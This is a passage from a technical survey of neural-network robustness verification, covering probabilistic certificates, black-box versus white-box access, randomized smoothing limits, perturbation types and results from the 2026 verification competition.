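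Their toy network shows how this can fail. One of its neurons receives 2·x1 + x2, with x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 3, so its true maximum is 7. After 10,000 samples and the correction, the estimated maximum is 6.99. For the network's output, the corrected estimate is 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. The final linear bound of 24.3 is still valid because the relaxation adds more than enough slack to cover the error, so validity in practice depends partly on how loose the relaxation is.

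In high dimensions the errors can be far larger. Marzari and colleagues also derive a bound without the tail assumption, from the chance that a sample lands close to the true minimum. In a unit square, a disc of radius 0.1 around a minimum in the interior fills 3 per cent of the area, and about 220 samples give a 99.9 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. In a 3,072-dimensional unit box, a ball of that radius fills less than 10⁻⁶⁵⁰⁰ of the volume. They acknowledge that this bound becomes too loose to be useful in high dimensions, so they use the tail assumption instead.

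The stated confidence of 99 per cent is also hard to reconcile with one of the paper's own tests. For 1 − 2mp to be at least 99 per cent with 1,024 neurons, p must be below five in a million. Marzari and colleagues report that they met this condition in their main comparison. In a separate test on one of the same networks, however, their bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once p fell below five in a thousand. The gains in the main comparison may therefore have been measured at a lower confidence than 99 per cent.

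Those gains are considerable. On seven MNIST and CIFAR networks with ten images each, the certified radius was 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's, and on three of the MNIST networks it was at least 1.4 times that of newer deterministic methods. With sampled ranges, α,β-CROWN also settled more instances from earlier competitions:

| Benchmark | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Settled with sampled ranges | Total time before and after |
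|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 26 s, 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 32 | 32 | 32 | 90 s, 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with bias-field distortion | 72 | 70 | 72 | 1,554 s, 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 18 | 24 | 1,430 s, 426 s |

All eight additional answers are "robust". The deterministic verifier had timed out on these instances, so the experiment has no independent check of those answers.

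### Can a method be complete and probabilistic?

Li and colleagues knew of no method that was both complete and probabilistic. Part of the reason is that random sampling alone can show that an input is non-robust but can't prove that it is robust. If a network fails on a region with positive volume, sampling will eventually find a failure, though this may take impractically long. If no failure has been found after a finite number of samples, the network might still fail on a region too small to have been hit.

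A smoothed classifier is often robust beyond the radius that can be certified from p alone, no matter how many samples one draws, so a failure to certify doesn't show that a counterexample exists.

In principle, a verifier could be complete apart from a small error probability. For example, one could make a complete verifier return a random answer once in 1,000 runs, but that would be pointless. A useful method would have to gain speed from the randomness. The branch-and-bound version of PT-LiRPA comes closest to that, often finishing sooner than the deterministic search.

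Marzari and colleagues give PT-LiRPA's confidence as 1 − 2mp for the whole search. But the method draws new samples for every case, and each new set of ranges adds a chance of error. With 1,000 cases, adding the error probabilities in the same way would give 2,000mp. Giving each successive case a smaller share of the error could fix this, but it would widen the ranges. The method would still rely on the tail assumption, so it is better described as a promising candidate for the missing category than as its first member.

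Sampling can't exclude tiny failing regions, but it doesn't need to when the question is about the violation rate. PROVERO always finishes, and it separates rates below θ from rates above θ + η with a chosen error probability. The guarantee doesn't cover rates between θ and θ + η.

### Conformal prediction for large outputs

Some networks have too many outputs for separate certificates. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, and if each of 1,000 pixels has a separate certificate with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, these chances add up to 100 per cent. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by bounding all the outputs at once with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate a range for the next one.

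The method draws m random calibration inputs from the perturbation set and gives each a score, such as the largest change in any output. It takes the kth smallest score as the limit. If m = 999 and k = 990, the score of a new random input stays within the limit with a probability of at least 99 per cent, taken over the random draw of both the calibration inputs and the new input. For a particular calibration set, the true coverage may be lower, and it exceeds 99 per cent in only about 54 per cent of calibration sets.

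Hashemi and colleagues therefore state two probabilities. The inner one is over a new random input, with the calibration set fixed, and the outer one is over the calibration set. Raising k from 990 to 998 raises the outer probability from 54 to over 99.9 per cent, while the inner one stays at 99. If k = m, the limit is the largest score seen, and the result is again the zero-failure formula. With m = 100,000 and 99.9 per cent confidence, at most 7 × 10⁻⁵ of the set lies outside the limit. This too is a violation-rate bound, so it does not rule out an attack in the corner of the box.

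The plain method gives each output its own interval, so the resulting box can be very loose. An earlier version by the same lead researcher trained a small ReLU network to imitate the segmentation network. The verifier NNV computed a guaranteed output set for the imitation, and conformal prediction then widened this set to cover the difference between the two networks. This difference is usually much smaller than the outputs, so the result is tighter. But NNV ran out of time or memory when the perturbation affected many pixels. The 2025 version replaces the imitation with a "clipping block" at the end of the original network, which uses the convex hull of sampled outputs. The block needs no extra training and allows perturbations of the whole image.

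Liu and colleagues apply a similar idea to YOLO, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects. They estimate that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for an input of 640 × 640 pixels. They instead use sampling to find a region that contains most of the network's outputs. A solver then checks that the post-processing step keeps a correct box around the object for every output in that region. This second step is a proof, but the region may miss some outputs, so the overall guarantee still allows a share α of failures. For α = 0.001 and 99.9 per cent confidence, their formula for the first step requires about 29,000 samples. The zero-failure argument would need only about 6,900, because the region depends on a single largest score.

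### Guarantees over the whole input space

All the guarantees so far apply only near a single input. A user may also want to know how the network behaves on inputs that nobody has checked. A useful classifier cannot be robust at every point, since some points always lie next to a decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) therefore adds a label for "not certifiable" and requires that no two points within ε of each other receive different ordinary labels.

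Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, accept a small share of non-robust inputs instead. They sample inputs and call a local robustness oracle, any procedure that checks robustness around a single input. The sample must form an ε-net, meaning that it contains at least one point from every region, within a given family, whose probability exceeds ε. Here ε is a probability, not a perturbation size. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions or classes, or on the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues seem to contradict this by listing the method among those whose computational requirements depend on dimension. The oracle may explain part of the disagreement, because certifying each sampled input still takes a lot of computation for a large network.

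Here the probability is over inputs from the data distribution, and the check around each input can still be worst-case. If an exact verifier certifies all 1,000 inputs in a random sample, the zero-failure formula gives 99.9 per cent confidence that at most 0.7 per cent of inputs from the distribution are non-robust. Similarly, Kaulen's certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent on 10,000 test images implies, at the same confidence, a certified accuracy of at least about 64.6 per cent on the distribution the images came from. If the check is only an attack, however, the guarantee covers only failures that this attack can find.

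*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws inputs from a generator, perturbs each one at random and estimates how the risk of failure varies across inputs. Because it samples both the inputs and the perturbations, its result includes no worst-case claim.

### Accident or attack

The argument for tolerating some failures is that a proof can be too strict. According to Marzari and colleagues, a single adversarial input invalidates the entire region, whether that input is an isolated point or part of a large unsafe area. They consider this overly conservative when failures are rare and the user knows how inputs vary. Baluta and colleagues add that many applications can accept a small chance of failure if it can be controlled, and that some proposals for self-driving cars set acceptable failure rates for perception systems.

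Baluta and colleagues also raise the objection that an adversary will look for the nearest failure, so perhaps only its distance matters. One of their replies is that smoothing works better with a base network that fails on a smaller share of the ball, even if its nearest failure is closer. This is correct, but it applies only to choosing a base network for a smoothed classifier. It doesn't protect a network that runs without noise.

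Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, raise the different objection that a claim about the probability that a failure probability is below some tolerance is hard to interpret, and that each layer of probability adds a parameter to justify. They propose a metric based on the law of total expectation and an exact hypothesis test. A single average would be easier to interpret, but it can hide how failures are distributed. An average failure rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every input fails under one perturbation in 1,000, or that one input in 1,000 fails under every perturbation.

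Which side is right depends mainly on who or what chooses the perturbation. If it is sensor noise with a known distribution, the violation rate under that distribution is the relevant quantity, and requiring a proof may rule out a network because of points that will never occur. Even then, a small rate can allow too many errors. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ allows about seven errors an hour. Reducing the bound to one error in 1,000 hours would require about 750 million samples without a violation.

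The distribution used for testing also has to match the real disturbances. If the density of the real disturbances is never more than 100 times that of the uniform test distribution, the violation rate can grow by a factor of at most 100, to 0.7 per cent. Rain or a dirty lens may mostly produce patterns that uniform noise almost never does, so no such factor is known. An attacker is the extreme case, because all the probability falls on one chosen point. The violation rate is then either zero or one, and a bound from uniform samples does not indicate which.

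## White-box and black-box access

The guarantees a user can compute depend on how much of the network they can see. Researchers usually distinguish white-box access, which covers the weights and structure, from black-box access, which covers only the outputs. Four levels of access describe the methods more precisely, and each level includes those below it.

| Access | What the user sees | What this is enough for |
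|---|---|---|
| Weights and structure | every layer and parameter | bound propagation, solver queries, branch and bound, semidefinite programming, computing a Lipschitz bound |
| Gradients | the slope of the scores at any chosen input | gradient attacks, training an add-on for the network, estimates such as CLEVER |
| Scores | one number per class at any chosen input | conformal ranges, score-based attacks, Lipschitz certificates if someone else supplies the constant |
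| Labels | the predicted class at any chosen input | randomized smoothing, violation-rate tests such as PROVERO, slower attacks |

Gradient access does not make any new family of sound certificates possible, because a gradient describes the network only near the queried point. Gradients mainly speed up the search for counterexamples.

Many online services return probabilities instead of scores. If they compute the probabilities with the usual softmax function, the margin is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.924 and 0.076 give a margin of 2.5. A service that rounds its answer to 1.00 and 0.00 hides the margin, so its users effectively see only labels.

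### What the attacker can see

The access a verifier needs does not depend on the access an attacker has. Smoothing needs only the network's predicted labels, but its certificate covers every point in the ball, including the worst one, which an attacker who knows all the weights may find faster. Only the noise used in future predictions must stay secret. If a system reuses the same noise samples for every input, its vote becomes a fixed function of the input, and an attacker can look for an input on which those samples produce the wrong label.

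Hiding a classifier's weights does not replace certifying its robustness. Aiming to certify a classifier, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DE-CROP*, used a model-stealing technique to train a copy from its predictions alone, and then worked with the copy's gradients. An attacker could use the same copy to prepare adversarial examples against the original.

### Why outputs alone are not enough

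Suppose a user queries the small network on an evenly spaced grid of 101 × 101 points that covers the square with ε = 1. None of the 10,201 margins is below 0.5, which is the true minimum. Now suppose that the owner adds the following term to the score of the other class:

4·ReLU(1 − 100·(|x1 − 0.51| + |x2 − 0.51|)).

An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, so this term takes only five extra neurons. It is a spike of height 4 at (0.51, 0.51) and is zero wherever the two coordinate distances from that point add up to 0.01 or more. The grid points lie at multiples of 0.02, so the term is zero at all of them. At the spike's tip, the margin drops from 1.48 to −2.52. Only the original network is robust at ε = 1, but both networks return identical scores on the whole grid, so no calculation based on these scores can tell them apart.

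The same construction defeats any procedure that makes a finite number of model queries. After the procedure has run on a robust network, adding a spike between the points it queried leaves the answers at those points unchanged. The procedure therefore returns the same result on the modified network, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. Gradients at the queried points don't help, because the added term is flat there.

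Random queries don't help either. If the square is divided into 100 million cells, a procedure that makes 100,000 random queries can hit at most 100,000 of them, so at least one cell has a chance of 0.1 per cent or less of being hit. If the procedure always certifies the original network, it has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of also certifying the same network with a spike in that cell. This rules out even high-confidence certificates for arbitrary networks. Bounds on the violation rate are still possible because such a spike takes up almost none of the square.

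The argument assumes that some inputs between the queried points remain untested, which is not always true of digital inputs. If an attacker may change only one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, by at most 8 brightness steps, there are 49,153 possible images. A user could query them all and prove robustness from the labels alone. For the full ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, possible images.

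### One outside fact

The small network has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the ℓ∞ norm, meaning that the margin changes by at most twice the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs. The spike raises this constant to about 800. A user who knows that the constant is 2 can therefore rule out the spike, and a single query is then enough for a certificate. The query at (0, 0) returns a margin of 2.5, so the margin stays positive for every change smaller than

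2.5/2 = 1.25,

which is the true radius. Interval propagation, with all the weights, certified only 0.625.

One query does not always give the exact radius. At (−2, 0) the margin is also 2.5, so one query again gives 1.25, but the true radius is 2.25. More queries can close much of the gap. The margin is 2.5 at each of the points (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which certifies a square of radius 1.25 around each point. Together these squares cover the square of radius 2 around (−2, 0). But covering a box with boxes of half its width takes 4 boxes for two inputs, 32 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image.

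This method needs scores. A label shows only that the margin is positive, and a margin of 0.001 would give a radius of 0.0005.

The constant also has to come from someone who built the network or can read its weights. Querying pairs of points and taking the steepest slope gives a lower bound on the constant, but a certificate needs an upper bound. If every queried point lies in the region where both neurons are inactive, every measured slope is zero, which would suggest an unlimited radius. The network's owner can multiply the layer norms to get a valid upper bound of 4, which reduces the user's radius at (0, 0) to 0.625.

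### Classes that a few queries can certify

Ashtiani and colleagues study which facts about a classifier make a finite number of label queries sufficient to estimate its robust loss. This is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong or whose perturbation set contains a point it labels differently. In their model, a third party knows only that the classifier belongs to a certain class and receives random inputs from the user's data. Its estimate must be within a chosen tolerance of the true loss with a chosen probability. The number of queries may depend on the tolerance and probability, but not on the classifier or the data.

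Black-box queries are enough to estimate the robust loss of a half-plane, which is a classifier with two inputs and a straight decision boundary. If the perturbation set is an ℓ1 ball, it is a diamond, and a straight line cannot enter a diamond without cutting off at least one corner. Five queries per input, one at the centre and one at each corner, are therefore enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 1,060 inputs, or 5,300 queries, give the robust loss to within five percentage points with 99 per cent confidence.

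Ashtiani and colleagues call such a set of points a witness set. For every classifier in the class, the labels of these points determine whether the perturbation set contains a point labelled differently from the input. The researchers prove that a finite witness set exists if the classifiers can cut only finitely many smallest regions out of the perturbation set, since one query per region is then enough. For linear classifiers, these regions are the corners of the perturbation set. An ℓ1 ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 corners, which is a practical number of queries, whereas an ℓ∞ ball has 2³⁰⁷².

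Ashtiani and colleagues show that half-planes are not certifiable under ℓ2 balls, which in the plane are discs and so have no corners. In their proof, an opponent answers the certifier's queries without first settling on a boundary. The opponent chooses each answer so that some of the lines consistent with the answers so far just cut the disc and others just miss it. Lines of both kinds remain after any finite number of queries, so the opponent can pick one that contradicts the certifier's verdict. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this only for deterministic certifiers and leave randomized ones to future work.

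Allowing a small error in the radius removes this obstacle. Suppose the certifier may return any estimate between the robust loss for a disc of radius 1 and the loss for a slightly larger disc. It can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. Eight corners are enough if the larger radius is 1.1, and 23 are enough if it is 1.01.

For other classes even this tolerance doesn't help. One example is the class of all classifiers that label a single point of the plane 1 and every other point 0. This class is very simple by the usual measure of complexity, the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points on which a class can produce every combination of labels. Here it is 1. But the point labeled 1 can always be one that the certifier did not query, like the spike in the small network, so the class is impossible to certify even though it is easy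 to learn.

Knowing a neural network's architecture is also not enough, because any two-input architecture with room for five extra neurons in the right places can contain an arbitrarily narrow spike. A known limit on the weights does help, because a narrow spike needs large weights. The limit implies a Lipschitz bound, so a user with access to scores can again cover the perturbation set with boxes.

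Ashtiani and colleagues also connect attacks to learning. Suppose an attacker can find every adversarial example for a set of inputs with a number of queries proportional to the size of the set. Then, for classes of classifiers that satisfy a certain compression condition, one can learn a robust classifier from relatively few examples. This is because any classifier in the class that gives the same labels as the attacked classifier at the inputs and the queried points must also have the same robust loss on those inputs.

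### Building the regularity in

Randomized smoothing avoids the impossibility argument by certifying a new classifier whose regularity is known in advance. If p is the probability of the top class under noise, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance for any base network. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by this Lipschitz constant gives σ·Φ⁻¹(p), the certified radius from the smoothing theorem. The calculation is the same as for the small network, except that the outside fact, the Lipschitz constant, comes from the noise the user adds. A narrow spike in the base network barely changes p or the radius.

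Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that computing the exact worst case of a smoothed score is intractable and would require white-box access, so black-box certificates for smoothed scores are a relaxation.

A customer can apply smoothing to someone else's classifier by sending it noisy copies of an input and counting the answers. This assumes that the service computes the same function every time. If the provider updates the model between certification and use, the certificate no longer applies.

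A bigger obstacle is that an ordinary classifier handles noisy images badly, and a customer cannot retrain it. The 2020 method *Denoised Smoothing* therefore puts a second network, called a denoiser, in front of the fixed classifier to remove the noise. The certificate applies to the smoothed combination of the two. Training the denoiser requires gradients through the classifier and, normally, the full training data.

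DE-CROP reduced the data needed to train the denoiser. Nayak and colleagues used 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images and created two extra images from each: an adversarial example close to the decision boundary, and an image whose scores lie between those of the original and the adversarial example. They trained the denoiser so that the classifier's internal features for denoised images matched those for clean ones. With σ = 0.25, their best conventional training gave a certified accuracy of 29.8 per cent at radius 0 and 9.2 per cent at radius 0.25. DE-CROP raised these to 57.6 and 27.2 per cent. Retraining the classifier itself on so few noisy images gave 10 per cent at every radius, the same as a classifier that always returns one class.

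In a black-box experiment, Nayak and colleagues had access only to the predictions of the original classifier, an AlexNet. They trained a copy of it, used the copy's gradients to train the denoiser, and then certified the original with that denoiser. Certified accuracy was only slightly lower than with full access, for copies with two different architectures. A poor copy cannot make a certificate false, because the final noisy queries go to the original classifier, but it leads to a poor denoiser, which lowers p and shrinks the radius.

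These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Later versions use ready-made diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, so nobody has to train a denoiser for a particular classifier. The Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues (2026) also works without noisy training data.

### SobolBox in the 2026 competition

SobolBox, which Sarthak Das of IIT Gandhinagar entered in the 2026 competition, uses only the network's outputs and no outside information. As described in the report by Ladner and colleagues, it first runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which fills a box more evenly than random points do. It then selects the regions with the most extreme outputs and searches them with a global and a local optimiser. If it finds a violation, it returns the counterexample. Otherwise, it treats the lowest and highest outputs it found as the limits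 of the network's output range, and declares the property proven if nothing in that range violates it.

A sound verifier computes a range at least as wide as the true one, whereas SobolBox's range is at most as wide, because it can only find outputs that occur. On the small network with the spike, a search that missed the spike would find margins from 0.5 to 2.5 and return "robust". Das therefore describes the positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". These verdicts come with no error probability, so they are not high-confidence certificates in the earlier sense. The zero-failure formula doesn't apply because Sobol points are not independent random samples.

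Nearly all of the positive verdicts that earned points concerned networks with very few inputs:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Properties "proven" by SobolBox | Most proven by another tool | SobolBox's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controllers | 4 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 115 | 139 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 5 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
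| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 1 | 45 | 0 |
| Images under camera motion | 5,376 | 0 | 93 | 0 |

SobolBox's 115 verdicts on ACAS Xu are probably all correct. The three white-box tools that settled all 186 properties found counterexamples to 47 of them, and the organisers would have penalised SobolBox for declaring any of those 47 proven. Although SobolBox does not use the weights, it was slower than α,β-CROWN, which had a GPU. On each of the first nine properties, SobolBox took 66 to 69 seconds and α,β-CROWN took less than three.

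The cGAN networks also have five inputs, so the number of inputs does not explain SobolBox's two errors on them. These networks generate an image and then estimate a distance from it. They have up to 68 million parameters, compared with 13,000 in ACAS Xu, and their outputs may change more sharply between the points that SobolBox tried. SobolBox appears to have missed two violations, because it found 10 counterexamples and gave 2 wrong answers, while three other tools each found 12 counterexamples. The penalties reduced its result to −110 points, so it scored zero on this benchmark despite answering 19 of 21 correctly.

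The scoring counts a positive verdict as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. No other tool proved more than eight cGAN properties, so SobolBox's ninth may be one that nobody has proven.

SobolBox's counterexamples don't have this weakness, because anyone can check them with a single run of the network. It found 49 of the 50 that exist in the SAT ReLU benchmark. For problems with true-or-false inputs, it uses a separate search that never declares a property proven, because a random search cannot establish that the property holds for every input. The same reasoning applies to its main mode. On the sentence classifiers, which have 30 inputs, it found 203 counterexamples, while the gradient attack in SuperSimple found 662. Gradients probably account for much of the difference, but the limit of 20 seconds per property also puts a slow search at a disadvantage.

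### Certificates with hidden weights

An owner who keeps the weights secret can still compute a white-box certificate, but customers have to trust that it is correct. To address this, the owner can show the weights to an outside auditor or use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving the result of a calculation without revealing the secret numbers used in it.

The owner would first publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner would then prove that bound propagation with these weights gives a positive margin on a stated perturbation set. Interval propagation is the natural candidate because it takes about as much arithmetic as an ordinary run of the network, and a cryptographic proof multiplies the computation many times. For branch and bound, the owner could leave the search out of the proof and prove only that the bounds hold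 for the final cases and that these cases cover the whole set.

A proof for one input covers only that input. The owner could instead prove a Lipschitz bound once for the committed network, and customers could divide any margin they receive by that bound.

In both cases, the customer also needs evidence that the answers come from the committed network, since the owner could certify one network and run another. This requires either a further proof for each prediction or a trusted party that controls the system. The certificates also reveal something about the network, since each radius gives a minimum distance from the input to the decision boundary.

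## Perturbations, architectures and network sizes covered

Even with full access to the weights, a method is of little use if it can't handle the network's layers or the perturbations that matter. The families of methods differ widely in which networks and perturbations they can handle and in how much computation they need.

### Changing the norm

The corners of an ℓ∞ ball lie much further from its centre than the middles of its faces. With d input values, a corner is at ℓ2 distance ε·√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has a radius of

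8/255 × √3072 = 1.74.

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, as is usual, this ℓ2 ball also includes changing one pixel from black to white, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73. An ℓ2 certificate for 1.74 therefore implies an ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 but also covers many other changes. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 implies an ℓ2 certificate for only 0.031. Certified accuracies in the two norms should not be listed in the same column, even if the radii look similar.

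Conversion allows a limited comparison. With σ = 1, the smoothing method CAT-RS certified 31.0 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 19.3 per cent at 2.0, so its figure at 1.74 is between these two. Images certified at 1.74 also have an ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255. Konstantin Kaulen's network for that ℓ∞ radius has a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent, so it is ahead on ℓ∞ changes. The comparison does not show which classifier is better on ℓ2 changes. Conversion also loses part of the true radius. The small network has a true radius of 1.25 in both norms, but converting the ℓ2 radius gives an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.25/√2 = 0.88.

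Linear bounds need no conversion, because only the last step of the calculation depends on the norm. To minimise a linear expression over a ball, one subtracts from its value at the centre

- ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients for ℓ∞,
- ε times the square root of the sum of their squares for ℓ2,
- ε times the largest absolute coefficient for ℓ1.

On the small network, this certifies a radius of 0.833 for ℓ∞, 1.036 for ℓ2 and 1.25 for ℓ1. The ℓ1 result is exact. Solvers can also handle all three norms, although the ℓ2 ball requires a quadratic constraint. A Lipschitz method needs a constant for the norm used, and smoothing needs noise suited to that norm, such as Gaussian noise for ℓ2 or Laplace noise for ℓ1.

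### Smoothing and the number of inputs

A Gaussian certificate converts to an ℓ∞ radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, which shrinks as the number of input values, d, grows unless σ grows too. With 100,000 samples, the ℓ2 radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a σ of at least 0.46. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range.

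No noise that is independent for each input value can do noticeably better than Gaussian noise if the certificate relies on p alone. Suppose the noise in each value has standard deviation σ, and the base classifier returns the top class whenever the sum of all values is below some threshold. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the sum by d·ε, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ·√d. For large d, the sum is close to normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the noise in each value. The attack therefore changes the smoothed prediction once ε exceeds about σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. A certificate that relies on p alone must also hold for this base classifier, so it cannot guarantee robustness to a larger ε.

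Three groups proved results of this kind in 2020. Kumar and colleagues showed that the ℓ∞ radius from independent, identically distributed noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Blum and colleagues allowed any noise distribution, including noise correlated between pixels, and showed that the variance for 99 per cent of the pixels must grow in proportion to d·ε². Yang and colleagues proved that class probabilities under noise cannot give useful certificates beyond an ℓ∞ radius on the order of 1/√d.

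All three results assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise and must hold for every base classifier with those probabilities. They limit what such a certificate can prove, but the smoothed classifier itself may be robust well beyond that limit. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier can exceed the limit.

The size of the problem also depends on what the extra pixels contain. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels in an ImageNet photograph produces a 32 × 32 image, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and divides the standard deviation of independent noise by seven. This reduces the σ of 3.2 to 0.46, the same as for CIFAR-10. High resolution is therefore a disadvantage only when the class depends on fine detail that a thumbnail would lose, as it does for many of ImageNet's dog breeds.

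### Patches, camera motion and words

A norm ball is a poor model of a sticker on a road sign, because the sticker can change a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. If the sticker's position is known, a verifier can use a box in which only the covered pixels vary, from 0 to 1. But a 5 × 5 pixel patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions, and the verifier has to prove robustness separately for each one.

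Levine and Feizi proposed a voting method in 2020 that covers all patch positions at once. A base classifier receives only a vertical band of the image, for example 4 pixels wide, and votes once for each of the 32 band positions. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 8 of these bands. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by at most 2, so a lead of more than 16 votes certifies the image against every position of the patch. The method resembles smoothing, but it enumerates all the bands, so the certificate has no chance of error.

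Geometric changes have few parameters but affect every pixel. The camera-motion benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues moves a simulated camera along one axis or rotates it about another, and records each pixel's lowest and highest values during the motion. The verifier receives these ranges as a box with 5,376 varying inputs, although the motion has only one parameter. The box contains many images that no camera position would produce, so a proof over the box is sound but must cover more images than necessary. This may be one reason the benchmark's movements are so small, about 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees in its proposers' example.

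Another approach makes the geometric change part of the network. In the benchmark of simulated image distortions, a generative model applies a shear to a handwritten digit and passes the result to the classifier. Only the generator's few control values vary, so the verifier can prove most of the properties. The guarantee covers the shears this generator produces, which may differ from those of a real camera.

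Changes to text are discrete. A 20-word sentence with five acceptable choices per word has about 10¹⁴ variants. Verifiers represent each word as a vector and enclose the vectors of its synonyms in a box or zonotope. *NLP Verification* (2024) reviews this work, which began with interval bounds and moved to tighter zonotopes. DeepT, for example, verifies transformers against synonym replacement.

The 2026 competition defines perturbations more coarsely for sentence classifiers. The benchmark's proposers rewrote each sentence in several ways, changing characters, words or the whole sentence, and used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing all the results. The verifier checks only a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes these numbers as input, so the proof doesn't cover the language model. The box may also miss paraphrases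 that nobody generated. The best tools found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, so this doesn't show that 662 sentences have a harmful paraphrase.

### Activation functions and attention

Smoothing accepts any classifier, but methods that use the weights need a bound for every operation in the network. Splitting a ReLU neuron into an active and an inactive case removes its approximation error. For a curved function such as the sigmoid, halving a neuron's input range cuts the error of a straight-line bound to about a quarter, but some error always remains. A search may therefore never finish on an input whose smallest margin is zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the verifier PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks only.

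The 2026 tools support different architectures and operations. α,β-CROWN handles convolutions, recurrent networks and transformers, with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions and pooling. PyRAT adds softmax and rounding down. NNV's developers list recurrent networks, graph networks, video classifiers and networks defined by differential equations. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. These differences matter on the power-grid benchmark, whose networks predict a grid's settings and then compute how far these violate the laws of power flow, using sines, cosines and squares. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 properties, Vibecheck 66, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19.

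Activation functions that jump between values are even harder to handle. The traffic-sign benchmark uses binarised networks, whose neurons output −1 or 1 depending on the sign of their input. No tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 properties in 2026, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. A network with jumps also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so methods that need one do not apply, but smoothing could certify it without modification.

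Transformers pose a different problem because their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on their product are x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1, which allow a product of −1 at x = y = 0. When x and y are always equal, their product is a square and can't be negative, but these bounds still allow −1. Softmax adds exponentials and a division. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presented the first verification method for such networks. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still describes the field as at a very early stage.

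The vision transformers in the competition support that judgement. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, reduced them to two or three layers with three attention heads each. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation after training. On 200 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 properties and Vibecheck proved 111.

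ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proven. This result needs independent confirmation. The proposers had removed images for which an attack succeeded, so a tool that simply reported every case as robust would probably also have received a perfect score. ACT proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 networks, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

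### Comparing two networks

Some properties involve more than one run of a network. Monotonicity compares a network's outputs on two inputs, for example by requiring a larger output for the larger input. Equivalence compares two networks, such as an original and a version compressed for a small device. Until 2026, the competition's specification language couldn't express such properties directly, so benchmark authors had to combine both copies into one large network. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one property.

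Bounding each copy separately gives loose bounds on the difference between them. For two identical copies of the small network and the square with ε = 1, interval propagation puts each margin between −1.5 and 2.5, so it bounds the difference only between −4 and 4, although the difference is always zero. Zonotopes narrow this range to between −2 and 2 because both copies share the variables that describe the input. These variables cancel in the difference, leaving only those added at the ReLUs. PyRAT's developers credit this kind of shared description for their tool's ability to handle the new properties.

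Two benchmarks in the extended track, the competition's second and less widely supported set, use the new format with several ACAS Xu networks. On the isomorphic-networks benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Every instance of the monotonicity benchmark had a counterexample; four tools found all 50 and CORA found 47. These networks are small, with five inputs, so the results show that the tools accept such properties but not that they can compare two large image classifiers.

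### Certificates for language models

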